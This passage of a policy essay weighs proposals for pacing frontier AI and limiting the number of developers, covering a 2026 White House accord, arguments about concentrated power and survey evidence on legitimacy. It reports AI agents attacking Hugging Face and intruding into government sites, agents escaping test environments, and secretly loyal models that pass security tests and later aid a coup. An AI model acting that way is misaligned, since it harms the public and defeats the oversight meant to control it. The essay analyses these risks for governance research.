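Events in September 2026 provided a partial test of this. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought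 an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles.
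- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Within four days, Sam Altman of rival OpenAI had called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, and Elon Musk had also supported a slowdown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined them, Fudenberg and Koh note, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Few industries could have reached the heads of their leading firms so fast, and this is the best evidence in these events for Olson's argument. Declaring support required little of them, however. ABC News pointed out that the companies could have slowed down at any time, but that competition, profit and pushback from President Trump all hindered a joint slowdown.

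### What the White House accord binds

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino lists four layers of control that the accord calls on frontier developers to establish:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. These should also stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
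- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure managers act on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Görgen, no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences for companies that broke the agreement but did not specify them.

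None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, how much compute it may use or who may train. An outside auditor is a weaker version of Amodei's first step, and the accord leaves out his second and third steps. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, was more satisfied and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

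The six companies signed a common text only 17 days after Amodei's essay, which suggests that small numbers make an agreement easier to reach. But they left out the limit on speed, which would have required the biggest sacrifice from them. The White House shaped the agreement and opposed new safety rules, so this isn't a clean test of Olson's argument. It does show that a small group can agree quickly on procedures without agreeing to slow down.

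Anthropic later went further alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. It would also delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares the offer to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The gap between 14 and 60 days fits Olson's expectation that one member acting alone will provide less than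 the group needs. A company that waited three months while its rivals did not would risk losing its place at the frontier.

### The smallest group: the United States and China

According to ABC News, Amodei expected bargaining to be harder between two governments than among six companies, despite the smaller number of parties. Of the possible agreements with China, he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

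The two governments have not yet achieved most of this. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But around the time of the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline could help contain an accident after it happened, but it would not slow either country's training.

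Unequal strength may be part of the reason. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that past strategic arms treaties either joined roughly equal countries or came after one side decided to accept a disadvantage because it could not win. He reports that some American policymakers want to extend their country's lead to as much as two years before negotiating, in the hope that China will then accept worse terms. This strategy gives a government a reason to race before it negotiates, even if it wants an agreement.

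Amodei's plan contains some of the same tension. He wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China but keep its export controls on chips, because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. China would then be negotiating a shared limit on the pace of AI development with a country that was also trying to keep it behind.

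## The case against concentration: power without checks

Critics of concentration worry that the winner of an AI race could do harm with an AI that works as intended, a possibility the race model leaves out. A head of government or a company's executives could use an obedient AI to seize power, and an agreement that removed most of their competitors would make this easier. Better safety research would not solve the problem, because it would not stop people from misusing an AI that obeys them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists several independent routes to catastrophe and argues that alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, would by itself close only one of them.

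### How control of AI could become control of a country

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that once AI is more broadly capable than people, a very small group or even one person could take over a country, including an established democracy.

The process would begin with sole access to the strongest systems. Developers use new models internally before they sell them, and competition gives them a reason to sell soon. A developer with few or no rivals could keep its best model to itself for longer. A handful of its senior people could then be the only people with superhuman help in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

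People who used advanced AI to seize a country would need fewer others to cooperate. Until now, they have needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners had to abandon a coup after three days, partly because elite units would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI systems in those jobs might never refuse. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI that was loyal to them alone, or a developer could build in a secret loyalty, so that a military robot might pass every security test and later help to carry out a coup.

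Outsiders would be less likely to notice preparations for a coup, because few people outside the licensed developers would have the expertise to recognise them. If a coup began, its opponents would have to resist with weaker AI than the plotters had. If there were several comparable developers, the opponents might find one willing to defend their networks or expose the plot.

No one has staged a coup with AI like this, so the argument rests on reasoning and the history of ordinary coups. It also depends on technology that does not yet exist, since armies still consist mostly of people. Limiting the number of developers would make sole access more likely and weaken scrutiny and resistance. It would have less effect on how far AI replaces soldiers and officials, which could also happen with 20 developers.

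Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, which would be impossible if an agreement allowed only one.

Governments could create such a monopoly without a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that if a government project took over most of the necessary compute, nobody else could train frontier models, even if the companies remained in private hands.

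### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Hadshar and Davidson consider the most concentrated arrangement, in which Western developers merge while China continues separately. They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because of the power it would concentrate.

The main attraction of concentrating development is that Western developers would stop racing each other. But regulation could also restrain that race. Competition also sometimes improves safety, for example when companies examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible.

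The effect on the race with China is uncertain. By pooling its chips, the United States might gain a larger lead, which could give it time to pause at the most dangerous stage. However, China might respond by merging its own developers or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Pausing might also be politically hard for a project set up to beat China, however large its lead.

The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would be easier to guard but a more valuable target. If it employed more people at more sites than the separate projects would have, spies would have more ways in. Forethought thinks merging projects would do more to stop theft by weaker actors than by China, which has greater skill and would have a stronger motive.

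Belfield accepts that his American-led project would concentrate power further, perhaps reducing four frontier projects to one. The merged project would have no Western competitor, less reason to sell its best systems, and closer ties to the US government. Rules could require it to sell access or forbid it to lobby politicians. But the government could later drop those rules, and a monopoly would not lose customers to rivals if it withheld its best products.

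Hadshar and Davidson name several ways they could be wrong. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% might accept more concentrated power in return for even a modest reduction in that risk. They also assume that the US government could regulate and protect several projects reasonably well.

They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one version, a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This idea is also useful for an international agreement, because it would limit training to a few developers without leaving the strongest models in few hands.

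### Power over others, even when used kindly

The coup argument is weaker if the licensed developers are trustworthy, but the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom raises an objection that would apply even then. In the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave's life depends on the master staying kind.

Pettit calls this condition domination. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies his theory to AI, quotes his definition: one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices that the other is in a position to make. Pettit's remedy, which he calls antipower, is for the weaker party to have some power over the stronger one. Citizens have antipower if they can vote their government out or take it to court.

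Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, applies the theory to whole peoples, arguing that none should live under the domination of another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. Excluded states could face all three: a licensed state, the body that issues licences and a licensed company.

Washington's June 2026 order cutting foreign users off from Anthropic's strongest models comes close to Pettit's definition of domination. The United States could interfere when it chose, and other governments had little means of holding it to account. By Pettit's standard, it made little difference that Washington later relented, because it could cut them off again.

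But the United States gave that order without a licensing agreement. An agreement could make excluded states less free by closing off their alternatives, or freer by giving them enforceable rights. These rights might include a guaranteed supply of models that no single licensed state could cut off, or access to a court that could suspend a developer's licence. The republican argument therefore counts against licensing without recourse, but not necessarily against licensing that gives outsiders strong rights. Among existing designs, Belfield's would leave the Netherlands some antipower because the project would need Dutch machines. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave Brazil very little, because only the United States and China would have vetoes.

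Many excluded states are not democracies, and Pettit holds that only states that represent their people can claim freedom from domination by others. *The Domination of States* (2016) disagrees, arguing that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people in their fundamental power to set up their own political order. On this view, Vietnam's one-party government would have a valid complaint about being excluded, though it might have none on Pettit's.

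Some philosophers, such as Ian Carter, reject the republican account and define freedom in terms of interference. In their view, an unused power restricts people only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. A licensed state could then answer the complaint by showing a long record of sharing its models. Pettit would also ask what excluded states could do if that state stopped sharing them.

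### Checks on the licensed few

Supporters of restriction can reply that three or four licensed developers would watch each other. How well this worked would depend on where they were based. Three American companies might expose each other's secret loyalties, but a president who wanted to abuse their systems could pressure all three. A Chinese developer would be beyond the president's reach, but could do little for Americans whose government had seized power.

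An excluded state would benefit most if the United States and China competed for its business, because it could threaten to change suppliers. If the two agreed on common terms of access, it would face a cartel. Wood, in *Republican International Relations*, considers reciprocal power between states untenable and argues that freedom from domination requires a global state. But a global state would have no outside rival, so only its internal checks could restrain it.

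Relying on developers to check each other's power also conflicts with the aim of slowing the race. Developers can resist each other only if their capabilities are fairly close, but a narrow lead also tempts the leader to cut back on safety. An agreement that relied on this rivalry would have to set a minimum level of safety for all of them.

Outside auditors could check who has access to unrestricted versions of a model and how much compute the developer uses internally. They would need the training data and the records of who had changed the model, because testing the finished model would not reliably expose a secretly loyal system that might behave well until a particular person gave it an order. They would also need to report to someone who could stop the project. Under the White House accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's board. If the government were the danger, a national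 regulator might be no better, and foreign inspectors would have more freedom to raise the alarm.

A third approach is to divide authority inside the project. One office might hold the weights, another approve each use, and a third keep the records. In a comment on the essay *How powerful AIs get cheap*, a reader argues that a government could in theory use nuclear weapons to blackmail its own citizens, but that this would be difficult in practice because so many people in the chain of command would have to cooperate. The same protection would apply to an AI project only while people filled its posts. If copies of one AI model with a hidden loyalty replaced them, whoever the model was loyal to could control every post. To prevent this, the project would have to reserve some posts for humans or use AI systems from separate developers.

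None of these checks has been tested on a project with the powers that critics fear. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that came close to being strong enough, and they ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful.

### Openness and resilience instead of licensing

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reject licensing and would rather prepare society for powerful AI to be widely available. Their *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written in 2023 when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that falling costs would soon put any given capability within reach of too many developers to police. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. They concluded that licensing would delay this spread by a few years at most. They also argued that it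 would leave thousands of applications dependent on the same few models, so attackers could exploit one flaw in all of them.

Their 2023 essay also cited Falcon, a leading open model that they estimated cost less than $1 million to train. That figure is no longer a good guide to costs at the frontier, where the largest machines cost billions of dollars. But the general point about falling costs has held up better, since open-weight developers still catch up with the leaders within months.

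Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being superintelligent. Its main policy is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse by concentrating power.

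*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that non-proliferation can delay the spread of capable models by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow the frontier so closely. To enforce it fully, governments would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to capable models, which would give them control over much of what researchers may publish. The American government once similarly restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

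Resilience would mean using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. For biological weapons, it would include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale people cannot match. These tools were freely available, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems.

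They concede that defenders may not adapt quickly enough. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and governments have so far invested little in resilience. Restricting access to the strongest models might help in the short run. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner also accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks and that society cannot yet reliably stop them, but she rejects strict non-proliferation as the only answer. She would use the time before a new capability spreads to build defences.

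The claim that restriction buys only a few months depends partly on developers' present freedom to publish, and an agreement that banned open-weight frontier models would probably lengthen the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that such a ban is the kind of control they fear, but that objection concerns the ban's drawbacks and doesn't show that it would fail. Resilience is also a less convincing answer to biological attacks than to hacking, because a company can repair its software after an attack but nobody can undo the deaths from an epidemic.

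Open models limit the leading developers' power only if a lead of a few months is not decisive. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to 10 years and to gain abilities that would overturn Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. The first developer to reach this stage might pull so far ahead that open models a few months old could not restrain it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this possibility seriously, but report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote in their first tests. They still expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience the most neglected defence. Amodei, by contrast, believes AI is already speeding up its own development.

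### How many developers would be too few?

In principle, the best number of developers is the one at which adding another would increase the risk of disaster by as much as it reduced the risk of someone seizing power. A simple calculation shows what anyone would need to know to find it. As in the earlier illustration, each developer has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. A lone developer also has some chance of enabling a seizure of power, and each additional developer halves that chance. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the two percentages can be added:

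| Number of developers | Risk of disaster | Sum of both risks if a lone developer's seizure risk is 5% | Sum if it is 20% | Sum if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 12.3% | 19.8% | 29.8% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 15.5% | 19.3% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 19.2% | 21.0% | 23.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 22.9% | 23.9% | 25.1% |

The best number of developers is one in the first case, three in the second and four in the third. But if each additional developer reduced the seizure risk by only a tenth, one developer would be best in all three cases. Extra developers might even increase that risk, since each has leaders who could plot a coup. If extra developers also made the race more reckless, each developer's 5% risk would rise, which would favour having fewer of them.

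Nobody has measured these quantities for real developers. Hadshar and Davidson say they have not modelled the trade-off between the risks. Forethought returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The International AGI Project Series*, which considers whether governments should develop AGI together. Forethought presents most of the work as unfinished and has no current plans to continue it.

Without such evidence, the argument about power is most persuasive against going from two or three developers to one, because that removes the last rival. It is weaker against going from six to four, which would leave several rivals. The number of governments involved also matters. An excluded state would have little protection against Washington if all three licensed developers were American. It might have more if one were Chinese, but that would make the race more hostile.

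## Whether good results can make up for exclusion from decisions

If a few licensed developers prevented a global disaster, they would protect people in the excluded states as well as in their own. Supporters of restriction think this gives the excluded states good reason to accept an arrangement they do not control. Critics reply that protecting people does not give anyone the right to rule them. Political theorists have long had a similar debate about bodies such as the European Union (EU) and the World Trade Organization (WTO).

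### Government by the people and for the people

In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) distinguishes two grounds on which people accept binding decisions. Input legitimacy ("government by the people") comes from institutions that respond to what people want, chiefly through elections. Output legitimacy ("government for the people") requires both good results and safeguards against abuse, such as independent courts. A licensing body that prevented accidents but answered to nobody would therefore fall short even of output legitimacy. But every veto that safeguards add makes it harder to act, and a body that needed the consent of 193 states might be too slow to stop a dangerous training run.

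For Scharpf, legitimacy matters because people who consider a government legitimate feel obliged to comply even when a decision goes against their interests and they could easily escape punishment. A state that considered a licensing body legitimate might forgo a secret training run that inspectors would have missed. Without that sense of obligation, it would comply only as far as inspections and sanctions could force it to.

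The more an institution asks of people, the more legitimacy it needs. For decades, few Europeans worried about the EU's lack of democracy, because the EU mainly removed trade barriers and regulated products, with broad support from governments. Concern grew once it began to affect jobs, welfare and security. A ban on frontier training would affect economic growth and defence from the start. Scharpf argues in a later work that when vital interests are at stake, it may take "very powerful arguments" to persuade potential defectors to comply.

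Scharpf doubts that good results alone can supply those arguments. He writes that in national democracies, one kind of legitimacy cannot fully make up for a lack of the other. Even an independent central bank depends on elected politicians, who set its purpose and can take away its independence. The European Central Bank is harder to control, but every member government agreed to its mandate by treaty. If three states licensed themselves, they would have no such agreement from the other 190.

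If the others did sign, Scharpf's test for the result would be fairly easy to pass. He thinks voters can reasonably ask only that an international agreement leave them better off than they would be without one.

### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane set a more demanding test for international bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They are concerned with legitimacy in the normative sense, meaning the right to rule. If an institution has this right, its officials are justified in making and enforcing rules, and the people subject to those rules have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they consider a rule mistaken. Serving people's interests is not enough to create this right.

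Their standard has three parts. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. The institution must meet three substantive criteria, which they call minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and institutional integrity. It must also give outsiders the information they need to judge it and challenge its goals. Suppose the United States, China and Britain formed a closed club that licensed only their own developers and denied advanced chips to everyone else.

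The club would have trouble meeting Buchanan and Keohane's standard of consent. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights keep consenting to it. A few refusals would not matter, but refusals by India, Brazil, Japan and most of Europe would. Even if these countries signed, their consent would have to be substantially voluntary to support the club's legitimacy. A small democracy that signed to keep its supply of chips would have had little choice, just as poor countries have little choice about joining the WTO. On this view, the consent of authoritarian governments is irrelevant, so neither China's membership nor Vietnam's refusal would affect the club's legitimacy.

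An institution is minimally morally acceptable if it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. A ban on frontier training would not by itself violate these rights, but the military strikes that Scher and colleagues allow as a last resort might. Refusing to share a model that could cure diseases is a harder case. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", assuming that an institution must provide something merely because it can. The club could cite this warning in its defence, but less convincingly than a bystander could, because it would also have stopped other countries from building such a model themselves.

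To pass the test of comparative benefit, the club would have to provide something that states could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy would also come into question if a feasible alternative offered much greater benefits and states could switch to it without excessive difficulty or expense. The club's supporters would therefore have to compare it with other agreements as well as with an unrestricted race. The obvious alternative is the certification scheme by Trager and colleagues, which would impose safety rules on frontier training while letting any state qualify. It also comes closer to what Keohane (2006), in *The Contingent Legitimacy of Multilateralism*, calls truly multilateral, meaning open to every state that meets specified criteria.

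Integrity concerns the gap between what an institution promises and what it does. In the 1990s, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) enforced its lending rules less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. A licensing club would have the same problem if it granted its members' laboratories exceptions that it refused to others. It would also lack integrity if its practices predictably undermined its purpose, for example if licensing two hostile powers made them race harder.

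### When the alternative is bad enough

Buchanan and Keohane treat the three substantive criteria as matters of degree. They allow that an institution that fails one or two could still be legitimate if there were no feasible alternative, life without any institution would be "sufficiently grim", and it had the means and the will to correct its failings. The best argument for an exclusive body starts from this exception, because if a training run in any country could cause a global catastrophe, an excluded country has as much to lose as a licensed one.

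A simple calculation shows how much exclusion a country might rationally accept. As in the earlier illustrations, each frontier developer has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose the disaster would destroy everything the country values, and that an agreement removes k developers without changing the risk from the rest. The country gains as long as exclusion costs it less than this share of its future welfare:

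1 − 0.95ᵏ

If the agreement reduced the number of developers from 20 to three, the country would gain unless exclusion reduced its future welfare by more than 58%. If the number fell from six to three, the limit would be 14%. The argument from good results is therefore strongest if many more developers are about to reach the frontier, and weaker if a lack of money and chips would have kept most of them out anyway. The calculation leaves out the chance that the licensed developers would abuse their power. Including it would lower both limits.

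Even a very large benefit would not meet all the conditions of the exception. Supporters would still have to show that no more open arrangement was feasible. The club would also need a credible plan to correct its failings, which would make a permanent list of members difficult to defend. Buchanan and Keohane state the exception only for the three substantive criteria, but excluded states would complain mostly about secrecy and their lack of consent.

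### The claim of those who bear the risk

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Australians had no say over the OpenAI agents that entered their parks app. Elections in the United States would not fix this, because American politicians answer to American voters. Buchanan and Keohane consider democracies' tendency to disregard foreigners a serious flaw and one reason the consent of democratic states is not enough.

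They do not, however, require that everyone affected take part. The world has no shared political community, and many of the states that would represent people in a global democracy are not democratic themselves. But these obstacles are a stronger argument against giving everyone an equal vote than against weaker forms of participation, such as a right to see the evidence, to object before a decision and to receive a public answer.

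The principle also limits what excluded states can claim. If India trained a frontier model, people in Brazil and the United States would share the risk and be entitled to some say, so the principle gives no state a right to train as it pleases. It is an argument against a closed club, but equally against the present situation, in which a company can impose risks on the world without asking anyone.

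Including those who bear the risk also has a practical purpose, because people can accept an institution for its results only if they can find out what those results are. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who will not let the buyer's mechanic inspect the car, so the buyer can reasonably assume the worst. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an institution is working well, but they can usually tell whether it is refusing to answer questions, and persistent refusal creates a presumption that it is illegitimate.

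Reporting to the members would not be enough. The World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A licensing club could similarly keep careful records for Washington, Beijing and London and leave everyone else uninformed. Buchanan and Keohane want the information to reach people who might challenge the institution's purpose, and they rely on independent groups to check and interpret it. The laboratory Transluce did this kind of work when it discovered OpenAI's intrusions into American government websites.

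A licensing body would have better reasons for secrecy than most institutions, because publishing model weights or its security details would spread the capability it was set up to contain. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm, and they defend a very strong presumption in favor of transparency that good reasons can override. The body could keep weights and security plans secret while publishing its licensing decisions, the reasons for them and a record of accidents.

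But information would not end every dispute. *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (Schaffer, 2010) criticises Buchanan and Keohane for treating political disagreement as a problem of knowledge. Indonesia and the United States might agree that a training run carried a 1% risk of disaster and still disagree about whether to allow it, because most of the profits would go to American companies. They would have to bargain or vote to settle that disagreement.

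### Proving that a disaster did not happen

Even with full information, a licensing body would struggle to prove its worth, because its job would be to prevent disasters that have never happened. A health agency can show that deaths from a disease fell after a vaccination campaign, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to compare with a decade that had none.

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5% a year if the agreement does nothing and 1% a year if it works. The chance of going ten years without a disaster would be 60% in the first case and 90% in the second. An observer who began by giving the agreement even odds of working would be only 60% sure that it works after those ten years, and would need about 71 years without a disaster to be 95% sure.

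A decade without a disaster would not persuade sceptics who thought the danger was imaginary, because they would have expected that anyway. Meanwhile, the agreement's burdens would be easy to see, including companies that could not train models and countries that had to pay for access. Support could therefore fall because the agreement was working. A disaster would not prove that the agreement had failed either, since there would be about a 10% chance of one within ten years even if it worked.

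Smaller incidents happen more often, so they would give quicker evidence. If the number of AI agents escaping their test environments fell from 20 a year to five, observers would notice within a year or two. But fewer reports could also mean that developers were hiding more escapes. The figures would persuade excluded states only if inspectors those states trusted could check them.

The quality of the body's work would then matter more. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, the political scientist Vivien Schmidt adds "throughput" to Scharpf's input and output. Throughput is what happens between the two, including how efficient, accountable, transparent and willing to consult people an institution is. An excluded state could not observe a prevented catastrophe, but its experts could read a safety assessment and judge whether it was competent. A body that wanted to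 rely on its results would therefore have to open some of its procedures.

### What people weigh in surveys

These theories concern when people ought to accept an institution. Researchers have also tested what leads people to accept one, usually by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of an international body and comparing their answers.

Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority May...*, surveyed 1,600 people each in Germany and the United States. Respondents read about a climate conference of 190 countries. The descriptions varied in whether decisions required consensus or a majority vote, and whether they took effect automatically or needed approval from the national legislature. Respondents understood that majority voting or automatic effect could reduce their country's control, but on average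 neither significantly affected how legitimate they found the conference. They considered it more legitimate if they thought it was democratic and effective.

This is encouraging for a strong licensing body, but much remains uncertain. Anderson and colleagues compared the version that gave countries the most control with the one that gave them the least. In Germany, the loss of control could have lowered the share of people who fully agreed that the conference served an important role by as much as 15 points, or raised it by as much as 3. In the United States, it could have lowered that share by as much as 5 points or raised it by as much as 13. More importantly, every country had a vote in all four versions. Being outvoted is different from having no vote, so the experiment did not test exclusion.

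Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, came closer. They surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF. Most respondents read a single favourable statement about each organisation and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading a statement. Across the three organisations, every kind of statement raised confidence:

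| Quality in the statement | Procedure or performance | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Performance | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Transparent decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Performance | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Performance | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

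Equal say had the smallest effect, which seems to favour an exclusive body that works well. But Dellmuth and colleagues point out that people react more strongly to bad news than to good. Learning that their country had no say might therefore lower confidence by more than learning of an equal say raised it. For the UN's work on military conflict, the closest of the three to controlling dangerous AI, transparency and benefits to domestic democracy had clear effects, but equal say and effective problem-solving did not. That comparison used smaller groups, so it could have missed real effects.

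The experiment also did not show whether one quality can make up for the lack of another, because no statement combined good results with an unfair procedure. Dellmuth and colleagues left such combinations to later research. They cite a study by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations are seen as less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

People also consider how a reform would affect their own country. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* reports an experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Respondents widely supported keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members, and wanted its decisions to be controlled by bodies that represented citizens more directly. But their preferences varied depending on whether their country would gain or lose influence. A licensing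 agreement would take influence from most countries, so its designers should not expect as much support as a strong international body would get in general.

### Surveys about AI

The largest of the recent experiments on AI found strong support for putting safety first. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the experiment, in which 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in December 2025. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preferences for government over company regulation and for international over national regulation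 were only about a quarter as strong.

In Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, people preferred international regulation to national. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. An agreement would probably exclude most of the countries in the first group. Their support for international rules may not extend to such an agreement, because the proposals did not say which states would write the rules or whether any would be barred from training. A respondent in Brazil who chose international regulation may have assumed that Brazil would take part.

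Americans' views on who should oversee AI depend heavily on how much control they think their country would lose. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose a form of oversight picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring AI, on a ten-point scale, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher. Yet 72% rated American leadership in AI at six out of ten or higher. In another American survey, Fathom's *AI Governance*, support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence dropped sharply when the question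 made clear that the United States would give up control.

### From public opinion to government policy

Governments decide whether to join an agreement, so surveys of citizens are indirect evidence of what governments will do. Public anger can make cooperation politically harder, as the mass protests against the WTO did, and a democratic government might leave a licensing scheme that its voters hated, though an authoritarian one has less to fear from voters. Any government may also know more than the public about its rivals' programmes and care more about military advantage. Survey respondents give up nothing by supporting a strict rule, whereas a government that signs one might lose an industry.

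Surveys of better-connected people only partly close this gap. Lundgren and Tallberg compared two groups of respondents: those with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, and everyone else. The first group put less weight on safety and more on government authority, but the two did not differ significantly on national or international regulation. Few people in the first group were likely to be officials who would negotiate a treaty.

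Governments can also influence the public. Anderson and colleagues note that a transfer of authority could cause a backlash if politicians or the media presented it as bad. Leaders of an excluded state would have good reason to present it that way if they wanted better terms. The licensed governments could make the body more acceptable abroad by giving other states a say, but they might lose support at home, since American support for international control seems to weaken when people notice what their own country would give up.

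## The charge that safety arguments protect technological dominance

Leaders of an excluded state could also tell their citizens that the danger is a pretext, and that the countries and companies that lead in AI talk about safety because limits on training would keep them ahead. If enough governments believe this, an agreement could fail even if the danger is real.

### Who makes the charge

The Chinese government and its newspapers made the charge in September 2026, after Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier. The essay also urged Washington to keep China from getting advanced chips and chip-making machines, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the state-run Global Times called the essay "in essence, a 'Cold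 War playbook' for the AI sector". China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering". Its commerce ministry, answering a separate American complaint about Chinese developers, accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

A few days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) claimed that the calls had an "ulterior motive" of keeping control of the market. Its main evidence was that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares to the public.

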